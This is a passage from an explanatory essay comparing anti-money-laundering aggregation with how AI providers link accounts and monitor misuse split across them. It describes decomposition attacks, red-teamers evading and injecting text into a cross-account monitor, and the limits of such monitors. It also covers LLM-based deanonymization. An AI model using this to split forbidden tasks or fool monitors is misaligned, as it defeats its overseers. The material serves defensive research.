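Hertha's gain was smaller than Aurora's, partly because Hertha's banks already had good models. Aurora's headline comparison replaces fixed rules with machine learning and also widens the view, so its gain reflects both changes. Aurora's launderers also worked across many institutions by design, whereas one of Hertha's patterns involved no network. But Hertha gave the payment system very little information and covered only one country, so it may understate what fuller sharing could achieve. BIS calls Hertha's improvement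 material but small.

Both experiments depend on laundering schemes that the researchers invented. In Aurora, the patterns stayed the same over time and no data was missing, which would be unusual at one real bank, let alone 29. Hertha partly addressed this by testing three patterns that were not in the models' training data. A payment-system model trained on other patterns found 31% of the accounts involved, but one that looked only for anomalies, without using past cases, found 5%. Across all patterns, more than nine in ten of the accounts that the anomaly detector flagged were innocent, because unusual behaviour is common among people who are not criminals.

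### Banks that tried it

In April 2024, Singapore's central bank launched COSMIC, a platform on which six large banks can share information about customers who show certain warning signs. Limiting sharing to these customers protects most people's privacy, and the sharing can stop a suspicious customer from moving to another bank. But the platform works badly against a scheme that is well divided among banks, because at least one bank has to become suspicious before the banks can compare what they know.

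Five Dutch banks took the opposite approach when they founded Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) in 2020. They combined coded transaction records and searched them for patterns that no single bank could see. When a bill proposed to allow joint monitoring on a larger scale, the Dutch data protection authority warned of mass surveillance by banks. The EU's 2024 regulation then limited information sharing between banks mainly to higher-risk customers, and the five banks began winding TMNL down.

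Privacy law most readily permits banks to share data about customers who already look suspicious, but when activity is split, no customer does. Hertha's design is a possible compromise because the payment system already handles the transfers and would send the banks only risk scores. It would still require someone to analyse everyone's payments, and BIS did not examine whether that would be legal.

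### Who pays for the reports

US institutions filed about 20.8 million currency transaction reports and 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 financial year. Banks can get into serious trouble for reporting too little, but much less for reporting too much, so they have an incentive to file when in doubt. BIS warns that this defensive reporting uses up public resources, and that some banks close the accounts of customers who seem risky. It cites an estimate that financial institutions worldwide spent $274 billion on compliance in 2022.

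The benefits are harder to measure. Hertha's report cites Europol's estimate that countries recover less than 2% of laundered money, and adds that as many as 95% of the alerts at many banks may be false. Neither number measures how much crime the system deters, and neither counts a launderer who keeps his money in a warehouse because he is afraid of banks.

The government has also pursued people who split up deposits of legal money. In *Ratzlaf*, the Supreme Court mentioned a case in which an "eccentric old woman" who kept hundreds of thousands of dollars in her house gave someone a large amount of cash. He deposited it in several parts, each below $10,000, and the government tried to take the money. An appeals court ruled that a jury could believe his explanation that he wanted to respect her privacy and feared a report might lead burglars to her house.

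Small businesses that handle a lot of cash are especially exposed because some regularly deposit a little under $10,000. In 2017, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had enforced the structuring law mainly against people whose money came from legal sources. A 2019 law lets the IRS seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or the owner was trying to conceal another crime.

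A bank is not allowed to tell customers that it has filed a suspicious activity report about them. This prevents launderers from learning that someone has noticed them, but it also makes mistakes harder to correct, because an innocent shopkeeper cannot explain her deposits to whoever reads the report.

### What an AI company could borrow

The most useful part of the aggregation rule is the phrase "by or on behalf of". It makes the person the unit, so a bank adds deposits made for a customer by employees to the customer's own. An AI company that applied the same rule would count the work of fifty subagents toward their principal's total. To define the unit for agents, it would also have to decide how long to keep adding and how to treat people who share an employer.

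An AI company could also prohibit splitting based on its purpose, as Congress did. Customers could still divide a job among many agents to finish it faster, but not to stay under a limit, and no amount would be automatically safe. The company would need evidence of purpose, though, and its logs might be no more help than the two shopkeepers' bank records. If an agent did the splitting, the company would also have to decide whose purpose counts, since the agent's principal may not have known about it.

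Hertha suggests that AI companies should not expect too much from a monitor that sees every account but knows only the timing and volume of requests. Such a monitor is probably most useful as a supplement to one that reads each account's content. Hertha's models also needed confirmed past cases, which banks have accumulated over decades. AI companies have far fewer, and they know only about the campaigns they caught.

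Two features of banking make aggregation much easier than it would be for most agent activity. First, banks have to identify their customers. Even when a launderer uses other people's accounts, each account has a name attached, and investigators can talk to that person. An account with an AI company may have only an email address and a payment method. If the customer bought access through a reseller, as in the distillation campaigns, the AI company may have no direct relationship with the customer.

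The second is that money is conserved. A launderer who divides $100,000 among twenty accounts still has $100,000 to move, minus fees, and usually wants most of it back in one place. Every transfer leaves one account and arrives in another, so the sending and receiving banks hold matching records. Aurora's graph neural network could follow the money from one layer to the next because the payments connected the accounts.

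Unlike money, information can be in several places at once. An agent can copy a document and leave the original in place, summarise a thousand pages in a paragraph, or use one answer in a hundred different tasks. The two tables revealed which staff had been ill only when the orchestrator joined them, and counting rows or words would not have shown a total crossing a threshold at that point. If the joining happens on the customer's own computer, an AI company sees no event comparable to the transfer that brings a launderer's money back together.

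Some of what agents do is closer to banking. Agents spend money, use computing time, and read records that a database can count, and each of these can be added up across identities. A company could set a daily limit on each, much as a bank applies the $10,000 rule, provided it knows which agents belong to which principal.

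## How identities are linked to one actor

An AI company often has to infer which accounts belong to the same actor, whereas a bank can usually look up who owns an account. Statisticians have studied this inference problem, called *record linkage*, since the 1940s, because hospitals and census offices often hold several records of one person that share no identification number.

Binette and Steorts (2020), in *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution*, describe the first automatic method for linking records, which Newcombe and colleagues published in 1959. Newcombe's team wanted to match 34,138 birth records from British Columbia with 114,471 marriage records. Spellings varied and some ages were missing, so no single item was reliable. By combining names, initials and birthplaces, a computer that could link ten records a minute found about 98.3% of the true matches, and only about 0.7% of its links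 were wrong.

### Adding up the evidence

In 1969, Fellegi and Sunter turned this method into a general theory. For each feature that two identities might share, m is the probability that they agree on it if they have the same owner, and u is the probability that they agree on it if they have different owners. The *weight* of an agreement is log₂(m/u), so each point of weight doubles the odds that the owner is the same.

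Suppose the odds that two accounts chosen at random have the same owner are 1 to 1,000,000. An AI company then finds that these two accounts share a payment card, are active at the same hours and connect from the same network.

| Shared feature | m | u | m/u | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card | 0.6 | 0.00001 | 60,000 | 15.9 |
| Activity hours | 0.8 | 0.05 | 16 | 4.0 |
| Network | 0.7 | 0.01 | 70 | 6.1 |

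The weights add up to 26. Odds of 1 to 1,000,000 have a weight of −19.9, which leaves about 6.1, or odds of 67 to 1 in favour of a link. Without any information about the cards, the odds would be about 1 to 900, and with the card alone they would be about 1 to 17, so neither would be enough.

Disagreement also counts, with a weight of log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)). A difference in cards has a weight of only −1.3, because someone with several accounts quite often uses several cards.

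A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, of which roughly 500,000 would have the same owner at these odds. Linking every pair that agrees on all three features would find 168,000 of these same-owner pairs and add about 2,500 false links. Linking every pair that agrees on hours and network, regardless of cards, would find 280,000 but add 250 million false links. Comparing all 500 billion pairs is slow, so most systems use *blocking*, which compares only records that share a feature, such as a network, and therefore misses same-owner pairs that don't share it.

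Fellegi and Sunter's method sorts pairs into links, non-links and possible links for a person to check. It leaves as few pairs to check as possible for whatever error rates the user chooses. In 1968, Tepping had proposed choosing the action with the lowest expected loss instead. If wrongly banning a customer is 100 times as bad as missing a link, a company should ban only when the odds of a link exceed 100 to 1. Odds of 67 to 1 would be too low for a ban, but could easily justify examining the two accounts together.

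A company can estimate u from random pairs, because almost all of them have different owners. Estimating m directly requires pairs that it knows have the same owner, and those may come mostly from campaigns it has already caught. Statisticians can also estimate both probabilities from the mixture of agreements in the data, without any confirmed pairs. Averages can mislead, because two records that share the first name Xander are more likely to match than two that share John. Likewise, sharing a small office's network is better evidence than sharing a mobile operator's.

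The calculated error rates have often been wrong. For the 1990 US census, staff set the thresholds by "eyeballing" lists of candidate pairs.

### When the clues are not independent

Adding the weights is valid only if the features are independent, both among pairs with the same owner and among pairs with different owners. In the example, they probably are not. Different people who share a card are often colleagues using a company card, and colleagues also share an office network and working hours. Suppose four-fifths of the different-owner pairs that share a card also share both other features. The chance that a different-owner pair agrees on all three then rises from 0.000000005 to 0.000008, and the odds fall from 67 to 1 in favour of a link to 24 to 1 against.

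A company could instead estimate the probability of every combination of features, but 20 yes-or-no features have over a million combinations. *Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering* (2016) explains that researchers usually cannot estimate this full model and so commonly assume independence. Binette and Steorts report a comparison by Xu and colleagues in which allowing for dependence improved accuracy when the features were poor at telling people apart, but made little difference when they were good at it.

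Agents' behaviour may be especially prone to this problem. *AgentAssay* (2026), which proposes ways to test whether an agent's behaviour has changed, measured 20 to 40 features of each agent's activity, such as how often it used each tool. In preliminary experiments, three to eight underlying dimensions captured the variation. Forty matching features might therefore provide no more evidence than a handful of independent ones.

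### From pairs to groups

A campaign may involve hundreds of accounts, so a company has to turn linked pairs into groups. The simplest method puts all accounts connected by a chain of links into one group. If A links to B and B links to C, A and C end up in the same group even if they have nothing in common. This method tolerates missed links well, because an account needs a link to only one member of its group.

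False links do much more damage. Suppose a school has 60 accounts and an accounting firm has 40. A teacher and an accountant share a flat, a network and a payment card, and both work in the evenings. If the company links their accounts, all 100 accounts become one group, and a ban for something that happened at the firm could also close the school's accounts. Pairing each school account with each firm account gives 2,400 pairs. Even if each pair had only a one in 10,000 chance of being falsely linked, the groups would have about a one in five chance of merging.

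Requiring every pair in a group to be similar would prevent this merger, but it would also break up real campaigns in which different pairs of accounts share different things. The company could instead require pairs to be similar only on average. Another method, *correlation clustering*, chooses the grouping with the highest score. A grouping gets one point for each linked pair it puts together and one for each unlinked pair it keeps apart. Merging the school and the firm would gain one point and lose 2,399, so they stay separate. Finding the exact best grouping is impractical for large numbers of accounts, but approximate methods exist.

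Sadinle's 2014 method assigns probabilities to whole groupings of records, so an investigator can tell which parts of a group are doubtful. He used it on testimony about killings in El Salvador's civil war, where several witnesses might have reported the same victim. Some newer methods assume that groups stay small as the number of records grows. This assumption is reasonable for victims or census forms, but less so for an actor who may have thousands of accounts.

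A company may need two sets of groups, a generous one for detecting campaigns and a strict one for deciding whom to ban.

### Accounts that act in step

Facebook joined linked pairs in this way on a very large scale. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, which looks for accounts that repeatedly do the same thing at about the same time. In one campaign, 450 accounts uploaded photos advertising diet pills for a week from a small set of internet addresses. A random sample of 450 ordinary accounts uploaded photos at scattered times from many addresses. Cao and colleagues suggest that attackers' accounts act at the same time partly because attackers have a limited number of machines, and partly because their customers set deadlines, such as a number of likes to deliver within a few days.

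SynchroTrap treats each action as a combination of an account, a time and an object, such as a page the account liked or the IP address it logged in from. Two actions match if they involve the same object and happen within a set period, for example an hour. The similarity of two accounts is the number of matches divided by the total number of actions, counting each matched pair once. If two accounts each log in 20 times from the same IP address and 15 of the logins match, their similarity is 15/(20 + 20 − 15), or 0.6. SynchroTrap links accounts whose similarity is above a threshold, which Facebook kept confidential, and joins the linked accounts into groups.

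Facebook then discarded groups of fewer than 200 accounts. Its security staff chose that cutoff because almost every account in larger groups turned out to be malicious. Facebook cancelled an action only if every other account in the group had a matching one, to avoid undoing what the real owner of a hijacked account had done.

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts on Facebook and Instagram. Staff checked random samples from five kinds of activity and confirmed that at least 99% of the accounts in each were malicious. For three of the five, Cao and colleagues could compare the results with those of Facebook's other detectors, which had missed about 87% of the accounts.

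If the samples were representative, about 9,000 of the two million accounts were innocent. Facebook asked accounts in large groups to pass a test, such as a CAPTCHA, before continuing, which made such mistakes less harmful. This response also let some attackers continue, and between 5% and 15% of the accounts in each kind of activity were caught twice.

A link in SynchroTrap is evidence of who controls an account, who may not be its owner. Of the accounts that staff reviewed for installing malicious apps, nearly two-thirds belonged to people who had lost control of them through malware or deception, and fewer than a third were fake. Hijacked accounts can have many real friends, which helps explain why SybilRank, a friendship-based method, ranked some of the accounts that SynchroTrap flagged among the most trustworthy on Facebook.

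Nobody knows how many campaigns SynchroTrap missed. A campaign with 50 accounts would have been too small for Facebook's cutoff. Grouping a week's activity took up to about 15 hours, and *The Art of Social Bots* (2019) notes that the system does not detect accounts in real time. Cao and colleagues proved that only a limited number of accounts can act on one object without detection, however many an attacker has. But with one-hour periods over a week, their formula puts this limit at a 50-digit number, so in practice the protection comes from the difficulty of avoiding synchronized activity.

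Synchronised activity is weaker evidence of a single actor when the accounts belong to agents. Many unrelated companies schedule automatic jobs for midnight or the start of the hour, so their agents would act at the same time. DeepSeek's accounts were more suspicious because they also shared payment methods. Grouping accounts does not show that they are doing anything wrong. @Scale's *Finding Clusters of Fake Accounts at Scale* (2016) describes how LinkedIn first groups accounts with shared characteristics and then classifies each group as benign or malicious.

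### Linking people by what they write

Two accounts with no card or network in common may still mention the same job, town and hobbies. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to link accounts from such details. A model first summarises each account's posts as a profile. The system then converts each profile into a list of numbers, with similar lists for profiles of similar meaning, and retrieves the closest candidates. A model chooses the best candidate or none, and in some tests a more capable model checks the choice. The system ranks the matches by confidence and keeps only those above a threshold.

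In one test, the system had to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, from a pool of about 89,000. Lermen and colleagues knew the correct matches because the users had posted links to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed those links, along with names and other direct identifiers, before the test. The system found 45.1% of the true matches when the threshold was set so that 99% of the matches it made were correct. It found 4.4% without the models' reasoning about candidates, and an older method that compared attributes such as cities and job titles found 0.1%.

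Another test more closely resembled linking one actor's accounts. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' histories into an earlier and a later part, a year apart, and treated the parts as separate accounts. The system searched 10,000 later parts for the match to each of 5,000 earlier ones. It found about a third of the matches at 99% precision.

The method did much worse when it had less text to compare. Given only people's opinions of films in different Reddit communities, it found 2.8% of the matches at 99% precision. At 90% precision, it found 3.1% of people who had mentioned just one film in both places, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Fragmentation therefore makes this kind of linking harder, because each identity contains less text.

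Every account in all these tests had a match to find, but most of the accounts a company would search for campaigns have none. Lermen and colleagues estimated that a simpler version of their system would still find 9% of matches at 90% precision if only one account in 10,000 had a match. That would require it to wrongly match no more than about one in a million of the other accounts, but they tested only 5,000 accounts without a match. Even if the system made no mistakes on those 5,000, its true error rate could still be one in 1,700, and at that rate nearly all its matches would be wrong. The results for accounts with a match are much better supported, although people who publish links between their accounts are probably easier to identify than people who want to keep them separate.

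A company could use this ability to detect that one person runs 50 accounts, and a government could use it to identify an anonymous dissident. Lermen and colleagues also mention whistleblowers and survivors of abuse, who may depend on nobody connecting their writing to their identity. Most of these people used to be protected because identifying someone could take an investigator hours. In a separate experiment, agents that could search the web correctly identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users, at a cost of $1 to $4 each. They also misidentified 25, which can do as much harm as identifying someone correctly.

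The same agents appeared to identify nine of 33 scientists from interviews about their use of AI, which Anthropic had published after removing some personal details. People's conversations with AI systems can reveal at least as much as forum posts. A provider that searched these conversations for biographical clues could link someone's work account to a private account in which they discuss an illness. It would also have to read a great many innocent customers' conversations to find a few campaigns. Lermen and colleagues did not release their code, but they doubt that model providers can prevent others from identifying people this way, because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking.

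### Whether agents are easier to link than people

Websites often recognise a returning visitor by a *browser fingerprint*, a combination of details such as screen size, fonts and time zone. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) collected fingerprints from 1,000 runs of each of seven browsing agents, and from 56 students using their own computers. The students produced 57 different fingerprints, and the most common accounted for 12.5% of their sessions. Manus, an agent that runs on remote machines, had the same fingerprint in nearly 97% of its runs.

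If other customers' Manus agents run on the same kind of machine, any two runs will share a fingerprint about 93% of the time, whether or not they have the same principal. In Fellegi and Sunter's terms, m and u are equal, so a match has a weight of zero. Fingerprints are more useful for agents that run on the customer's own computer, because the fingerprints mostly reflect that computer. Three of these agents had identical fingerprints when the researchers ran them on the same Mac.

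A classifier could tell the agents apart almost perfectly by their behaviour. Some pasted text, others typed it faster than a person could, and their mouse pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked. These habits come from the software, so they help identify which product is visiting but not whose agent it is. They also vary with the task, so the classifier's F₁ score (which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from above 0.99 to between 0.63 and 0.80 on a kind of task missing from its training data.

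Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, likewise identified which of six agent products was visiting a test website. Their classifier made no mistakes, although each agent had visited only 30 times, always with the same instructions. Kang and colleagues cite research by Crichton and others on 150,000 people, who lost 78% to 85% of their anonymity within the first minute of a browsing session. Browsing habits distinguish individual people much better than they distinguish individual users of agents, because thousands of strangers can use agents with the same habits.

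A company could also try to identify the language model behind an agent. Wang, Xie and colleagues did this in *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) by giving coding agents six small tasks. The tasks revealed, for example, whether the agents checked their edits and what they did when a test contradicted the instructions. The method picked the right model out of 24 between 91% and 99% of the time, depending on the software that ran the agent. When it also had to recognise when a model was not on its list, its balanced accuracy, which weights known and unknown models equally, was about 80%.

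Even if the model behind each identity were identified perfectly, a match would be weak evidence that the identities share a principal. If the 24 models were equally popular, a match would multiply the odds by at most 24. This is a weight of 4.6, and overcoming starting odds of 1 to 1,000,000 takes a weight of almost 20. If half of all agents used one model, a match on that model would at most double the odds.

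None of these three studies tested whether two agents had the same principal. An agent's instructions may be better evidence of who its principal is than its habits are, because the principal often writes the instructions. Wang, Xie and colleagues mention earlier research that inferred an agent's standing instructions from its conversations, and an AI company can often read the instructions directly. Two agents with the same unusual instructions are probably connected, unless both principals copied a popular template.

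Agents are likely to be harder than people to link by biographical details, since an orchestrator has little reason to mention anyone's school or hobbies when it tells a subagent to search a database. But it does have to specify the database. If 50 accounts with nothing else in common all ask about the servers of one small company, that shared target may be the best clue that one actor controls them.

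## Monitors that read across accounts, and what they cannot infer

If 50 accounts all send requests about the servers of one small company, a monitor can detect the pattern only if it stores requests from earlier accounts and compares them with new ones. Several research groups have built monitors that do this, and some catch split activity that an ordinary monitor misses. These monitors assess whether requests fit together, but the provider's records may not show whether one person is combining the answers.

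### One user's most suspicious requests

The simplest version gives the monitor a memory for each user. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested such a monitor on biology questions that leading AI models refuse to answer. A weaker model split each question into several that looked more innocent. They also split questions on similar subjects that the leading models answer freely, and the monitor had to tell the two kinds of pieces apart.

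The first monitor tested was Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3, which reads one request at a time. Its performance was measured by *AUC*, the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful item as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The classifier reached 0.60, and 0.76 after training on a fifth of the test material, which is more help than a real provider would get.

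In the version with a memory, the classifier scores each of a user's requests, up to 400 in the experiment, and the monitor keeps the 30 with the highest scores. A language model then reads those 30 together and decides whether the user is harmful. If so, the provider refuses the user's later requests. Keeping the latest 30 requests would be simpler, but a user who sends many ordinary requests would push the suspicious ones out of the memory.

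The memory raised the small classifier's AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79. It raised the AUC of a larger model, Llama 3 70B, from 0.71 to 0.86, so most of the benefit depended on using a model that could interpret 30 requests at once.

False alarms remained common. In one test, only one in 400 of a harmful user's requests belonged to the harmful task. At a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful cases, about 18% of the flags were correct with the memory and 0.4% without it. The two figures are not quite comparable, because one counts users and the other counts requests. But at every level of dilution in the test, more than four in five of the users that the monitor flagged were innocent. (The paper labels this a false positive rate, but it is a share of the flags, not of the harmless users.)

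The design also assumes that the provider can trace all of a user's requests to one stable account. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use several accounts, but argue that opening them takes money and effort and may itself look unusual. The laboratories behind the distillation campaigns used multiple accounts anyway. With a separate memory for each account, the design would never have compared requests across them.

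### Filing requests by what they are about

In their 2026 paper, Brown and a partly different group of colleagues no longer assumed a stable account. Their cross-account monitor sorts requests by subject, regardless of who sent them.

When a request arrives, an ordinary monitor reads it along with the rest of the conversation and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. If the score is high enough, the monitor refuses the request. Otherwise, the system converts the conversation into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

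The system then compares this list with the average list of each existing *cluster*, a group of related conversations from any account. If the closest cluster is similar enough, the conversation joins it and shifts its average slightly. Otherwise, the conversation starts a new cluster. This is much faster than comparing each conversation with every earlier one. If a million stored conversations form 10,000 clusters, the system makes 10,000 comparisons instead of a million.

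The system keeps each cluster's most suspicious conversations, sorted by score and without duplicates. Usually the new request then goes ahead without further review. The system calls a language model only if the request's own score is fairly high but not high enough for immediate refusal, or if the cluster has collected several suspicious conversations and the sum of its highest scores has passed a threshold. The language model reads the cluster's most suspicious conversations, each labeled with its session, and decides whether to allow the new request.

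Suppose the ordinary monitor refuses requests that score at least 0.9, and a cluster triggers a review when its three highest scores add up to at least 1.5. Three accounts ask about the same small company's network, and their requests score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The ordinary monitor alone would allow all three. But the third request brings the cluster's sum to 1.5, so the language model reads the three conversations together before the third account gets an answer.

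Brown and colleagues instruct the language model to give much more weight to suspicious steps repeated across sessions than to those repeated within one session. They also tell it not to refuse a request just because it mentions software vulnerabilities or security contests. The model has to assess whether requests from different accounts look like parts of one attack, but not whether the accounts have the same owner, so it may refuse an unrelated user whose request happens to fit.

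### Results in simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on cybersecurity exercises that an orchestrator had split across several accounts. They treated any attempt to solve the exercises as forbidden. They hid the attacks among recordings of ordinary work by coding and web agents, with either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and repeated the test with five different samples of harmless traffic. Both the cross-account monitor and the ordinary monitor used GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model.

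| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Cross-account | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The ordinary monitor did better than one might expect against attacks designed to look harmless in each account, partly because the scoring was generous and counted a campaign as caught after one refusal.

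With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, a more sensitive setting raised the cross-account monitor's recall to 85.0%, at a false positive rate of 4.30%. The ordinary monitor reached the same recall at a false positive rate of 9.01%. Among 27,200 harmless conversations, the cross-account monitor would interrupt about 1,170 and the ordinary monitor about 2,450. The difference is large, but even the strictest setting in the table would interrupt 14,700 of every million harmless conversations, which is probably too many for automatic refusals.

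The cross-account monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. It added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic, because few requests needed a second check.

According to Brown and colleagues, the advantage over an ordinary monitor persists but narrows when the harmless background becomes very large. This is hard to see in the table because the comparisons at the two ratios use different false positive rates. The advantage probably narrows because popular subjects attract many innocent people, and a few of their requests will look suspicious by chance. If one innocent request in 100 scores above 0.5, a cluster of 1,000 innocent requests will contain about ten that do, which is enough to trigger reviews without any attack. Real services also have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

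### Two months of attempts to defeat it

Six people then spent two months trying to get past successive versions of the monitor. Unlike real attackers, they could see its scores and clusters. They made more than 100,000 attempts over 2,985 sessions, using 1,159 user names.

Their work revealed two weaknesses. Parts of the same campaign sometimes landed in neighbouring clusters, so no cluster collected enough evidence for a timely review. Ambiguous conversations could also stay in a cluster's memory for too long, which caused false alarms. In response, Brown and colleagues let a request draw on several related clusters, and removed duplicates so the memory held only the most suspicious material.

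The monitor was also good at catching *jailbreaks*, prompts written to make a model ignore its safety rules. People who write jailbreaks try many variations and often reuse them after switching accounts. Several variations seen together are easier to recognise than one, which may just look odd. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity from other sessions accumulated. Further activity within a single conversation did not have this effect once the conversation had passed a few thousand words.

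Some testers planted text in their conversations to mislead the reviewing language model. The monitor caught 528 of 644 such sessions, or 82%. It also caught all 29 sessions in which a tester split a task within a single conversation.

Brown and colleagues' monitor works when the pieces of a campaign are similar enough to end up in the same clusters. They expect that a sufficiently determined attacker could still hide some of the evidence.

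### Grouping by meaning alone

The pieces of one objective may concern quite different subjects, and an ordinary embedding model will not place such pieces close together. To address this, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, collected about 8,700 malicious objectives, had language models split each into pieces, and trained an embedding model to give pieces of the same objective similar embeddings.

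This training can also make requests from unrelated people with similar interests look like one coordinated attack. TwinGate therefore uses a second embedding model, which did not receive the training, to avoid treating a harmless request as suspicious merely because its subject overlaps with earlier requests.

TwinGate uses no account names, session numbers or internet addresses. On objectives that were not in its training data, it had a recall above 76% and a false positive rate below 0.2%. The tests were too different for a direct comparison with the results of Brown and colleagues, though TwinGate's look far better. TwinGate was tested on short written requests rather than on agents at work, and the harmless requests in its test generally did not ask for the same things as the pieces of the attacks. A later paper by the same first author changed this second condition and reported much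 worse results.

### Reading more of the record

A provider that has gathered the right sessions still has to decide how much of them to read. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compares three options using the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model read each session separately, the complete log of all sessions in order, or a memory of up to 50 messages that another program had ranked as the most surprising.

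The test had 54 invented scenarios, each a log of about 20 sessions. Of these, 26 contained an attack and 14 contained ordinary work. The other 14 were harmless but resembled an attack, such as a long series of routine approvals followed by one more request for approval.

In the easier version of the test, every attack included at least one session that looked suspicious on its own. For the harder version, another model reworded those sessions but had to keep concrete details such as file names and web addresses. After the rewording, the model that read sessions separately found nothing wrong with any session in 12 of the 26 attacks.

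| What the model read | Attacks caught, easier version | Attacks caught, harder version | False alarms, ordinary work | False alarms, attack-like work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| The complete log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Up to 50 ranked messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

Giving the model the complete log was surprisingly unhelpful. In the harder version, it caught five attacks that session-by-session reading had missed, but missed six that session-by-session reading had caught. The longest log filled less than 15% of the model's context window, so the logs were not too long. The model apparently gave less weight to the few remaining suspicious sessions when they appeared among dozens that looked like authorised work. The ranked memory removed much of that harmless material before the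 model read anything.

These numbers are only a rough guide. Catching 19 of 26 attacks is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 54% to 86%, and catching 13 with a rate from 32% to 68%, so the ranges overlap. All the models came from Anthropic, and Azarafrooz, who works at Intrinsec AI, did not try to improve the prompts. Azarafrooz calls the results directional for these reasons. The test also gave each monitor a log containing the entire attack, whereas a provider would first have to find the sessions that belong in the log.

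A monitor with all the evidence can also be slow to recognise harm. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor set-ups on conversations in which a user requested a harmful task piece by piece. The better set-ups could usually tell these conversations from harmless ones, but all 17 were poor at identifying when the agent's work became harmful. The timing matters when an agent is about to send out stolen data, because nobody can get the data back afterwards.

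### What one provider says it runs

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several layers of monitoring. Models called classifiers check conversations for particular violations in real time, and other automated systems and human reviewers also look for harm.

Some of these systems read across conversations. In 2025, Anthropic described *hierarchical summarisation*, in which a model summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries. This can reveal harm that is visible only when many interactions are viewed together, such as a click farm, which generates fake clicks in bulk. Human reviewers can then concentrate on the most worrying material. The same rules govern access to the summaries and to the original conversations.

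*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes another Anthropic system, which groups summaries of conversations by subject. Anthropic used it to find and ban a network of automated accounts that were writing spam for search engines with the free version of Claude. The coordination was not visible in any single conversation. Anthropic later said it had used Clio, hierarchical summarisation and classifiers together to investigate and ban accounts in several other cases, including a commercial influence operation.

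Those cases show that reading across accounts finds real campaigns, but they don't show what share of campaigns it finds. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues point out that Clio's developers published no measurements of how well it detects coordinated abuse. Clio also does a different job from the 2026 cross-account monitor. It groups conversations after they have happened, and Brown and colleagues consider regrouping all past conversations too slow and expensive for deciding whether to answer a new request.

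### Two worlds with the same records

The monitors above improve on reading one account at a time, but all are limited in what they can infer. In the earlier example, two tables together reveal which staff have been ill. One account might ask an AI service for the table of names while another asks for the table of medical leave.

The same person might control both accounts and join the tables at home. Or a facilities manager might have asked for the first table and a personnel officer for the second, with neither ever seeing the other's. The requests, accounts, times and answers could be the same in both cases, with the only difference being what happens to the tables after they leave the service.

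*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves this. A monitor that receives identical records must make the same decisions in both worlds, or make them with the same probabilities if it decides partly at random. It therefore misses the attack in the first world if it allows both requests, and refuses an innocent person in the second if it refuses one.

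A more intelligent monitor would have the same problem. The proof covers anything the service can calculate from its records, including embeddings, suspicion scores, the answers it is about to give and the internal activity of its own models. Calculation can only extract information already in the records, and these records contain nothing about who joined the tables.

The monitor would still have good reason to refuse if most people who requested such tables in the past had turned out to be attackers. But it could not tell from the new records, or find out afterwards, whether it had stopped an attack or inconvenienced a personnel officer.

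### How many honest requests a defence must refuse

If a monitor cannot tell an attacker's request from an honest one, it can stop attacks only by refusing some honest requests too. Sun and colleagues calculated the smallest number of honest requests it has to refuse.

Suppose an attacker needs both the table of names and the table of medical leave. During the same period, 40 honest users request the table of names and ten request the table of medical leave. The defence that is certain to stop the attacker and affects the fewest honest users is to refuse all 11 requests for the medical leave table, ten of which are honest. Refusing every request for the table of names would also work, but it would affect 40 honest users.

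The service could also toss a coin and refuse all 11 requests only if it comes up heads. This would stop half the attacks and refuse five honest requests on average. No method can do better, because the attacker's request is equally likely to be any of the 11. A monitor that refuses it half the time also has to refuse the other ten half the time.

The general formula, for an attacker who tries only once, is

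minimum attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D).

B is the average number of honest requests that the service refuses during one campaign, counting only requests for the same things the attack asks for. To get D, the service takes each harmful task it wants to prevent, finds the piece that the fewest honest users request, and counts those honest requests. It then adds up the counts for all the tasks, because it has to guard against every task without knowing which one the attacker has chosen. The example has only one task, so D is 10, and refusing five honest requests gives 1 − 5/10, or 50%.

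Sun and colleagues applied the formula to 91 harmful programming tasks with 365 pieces in total. They first assumed that each piece had one honest user asking for it. Every task then has a piece that only one honest user needs, so D is 91. Stopping every attack means refusing 91 of the 365 honest requests, or 24.93%.

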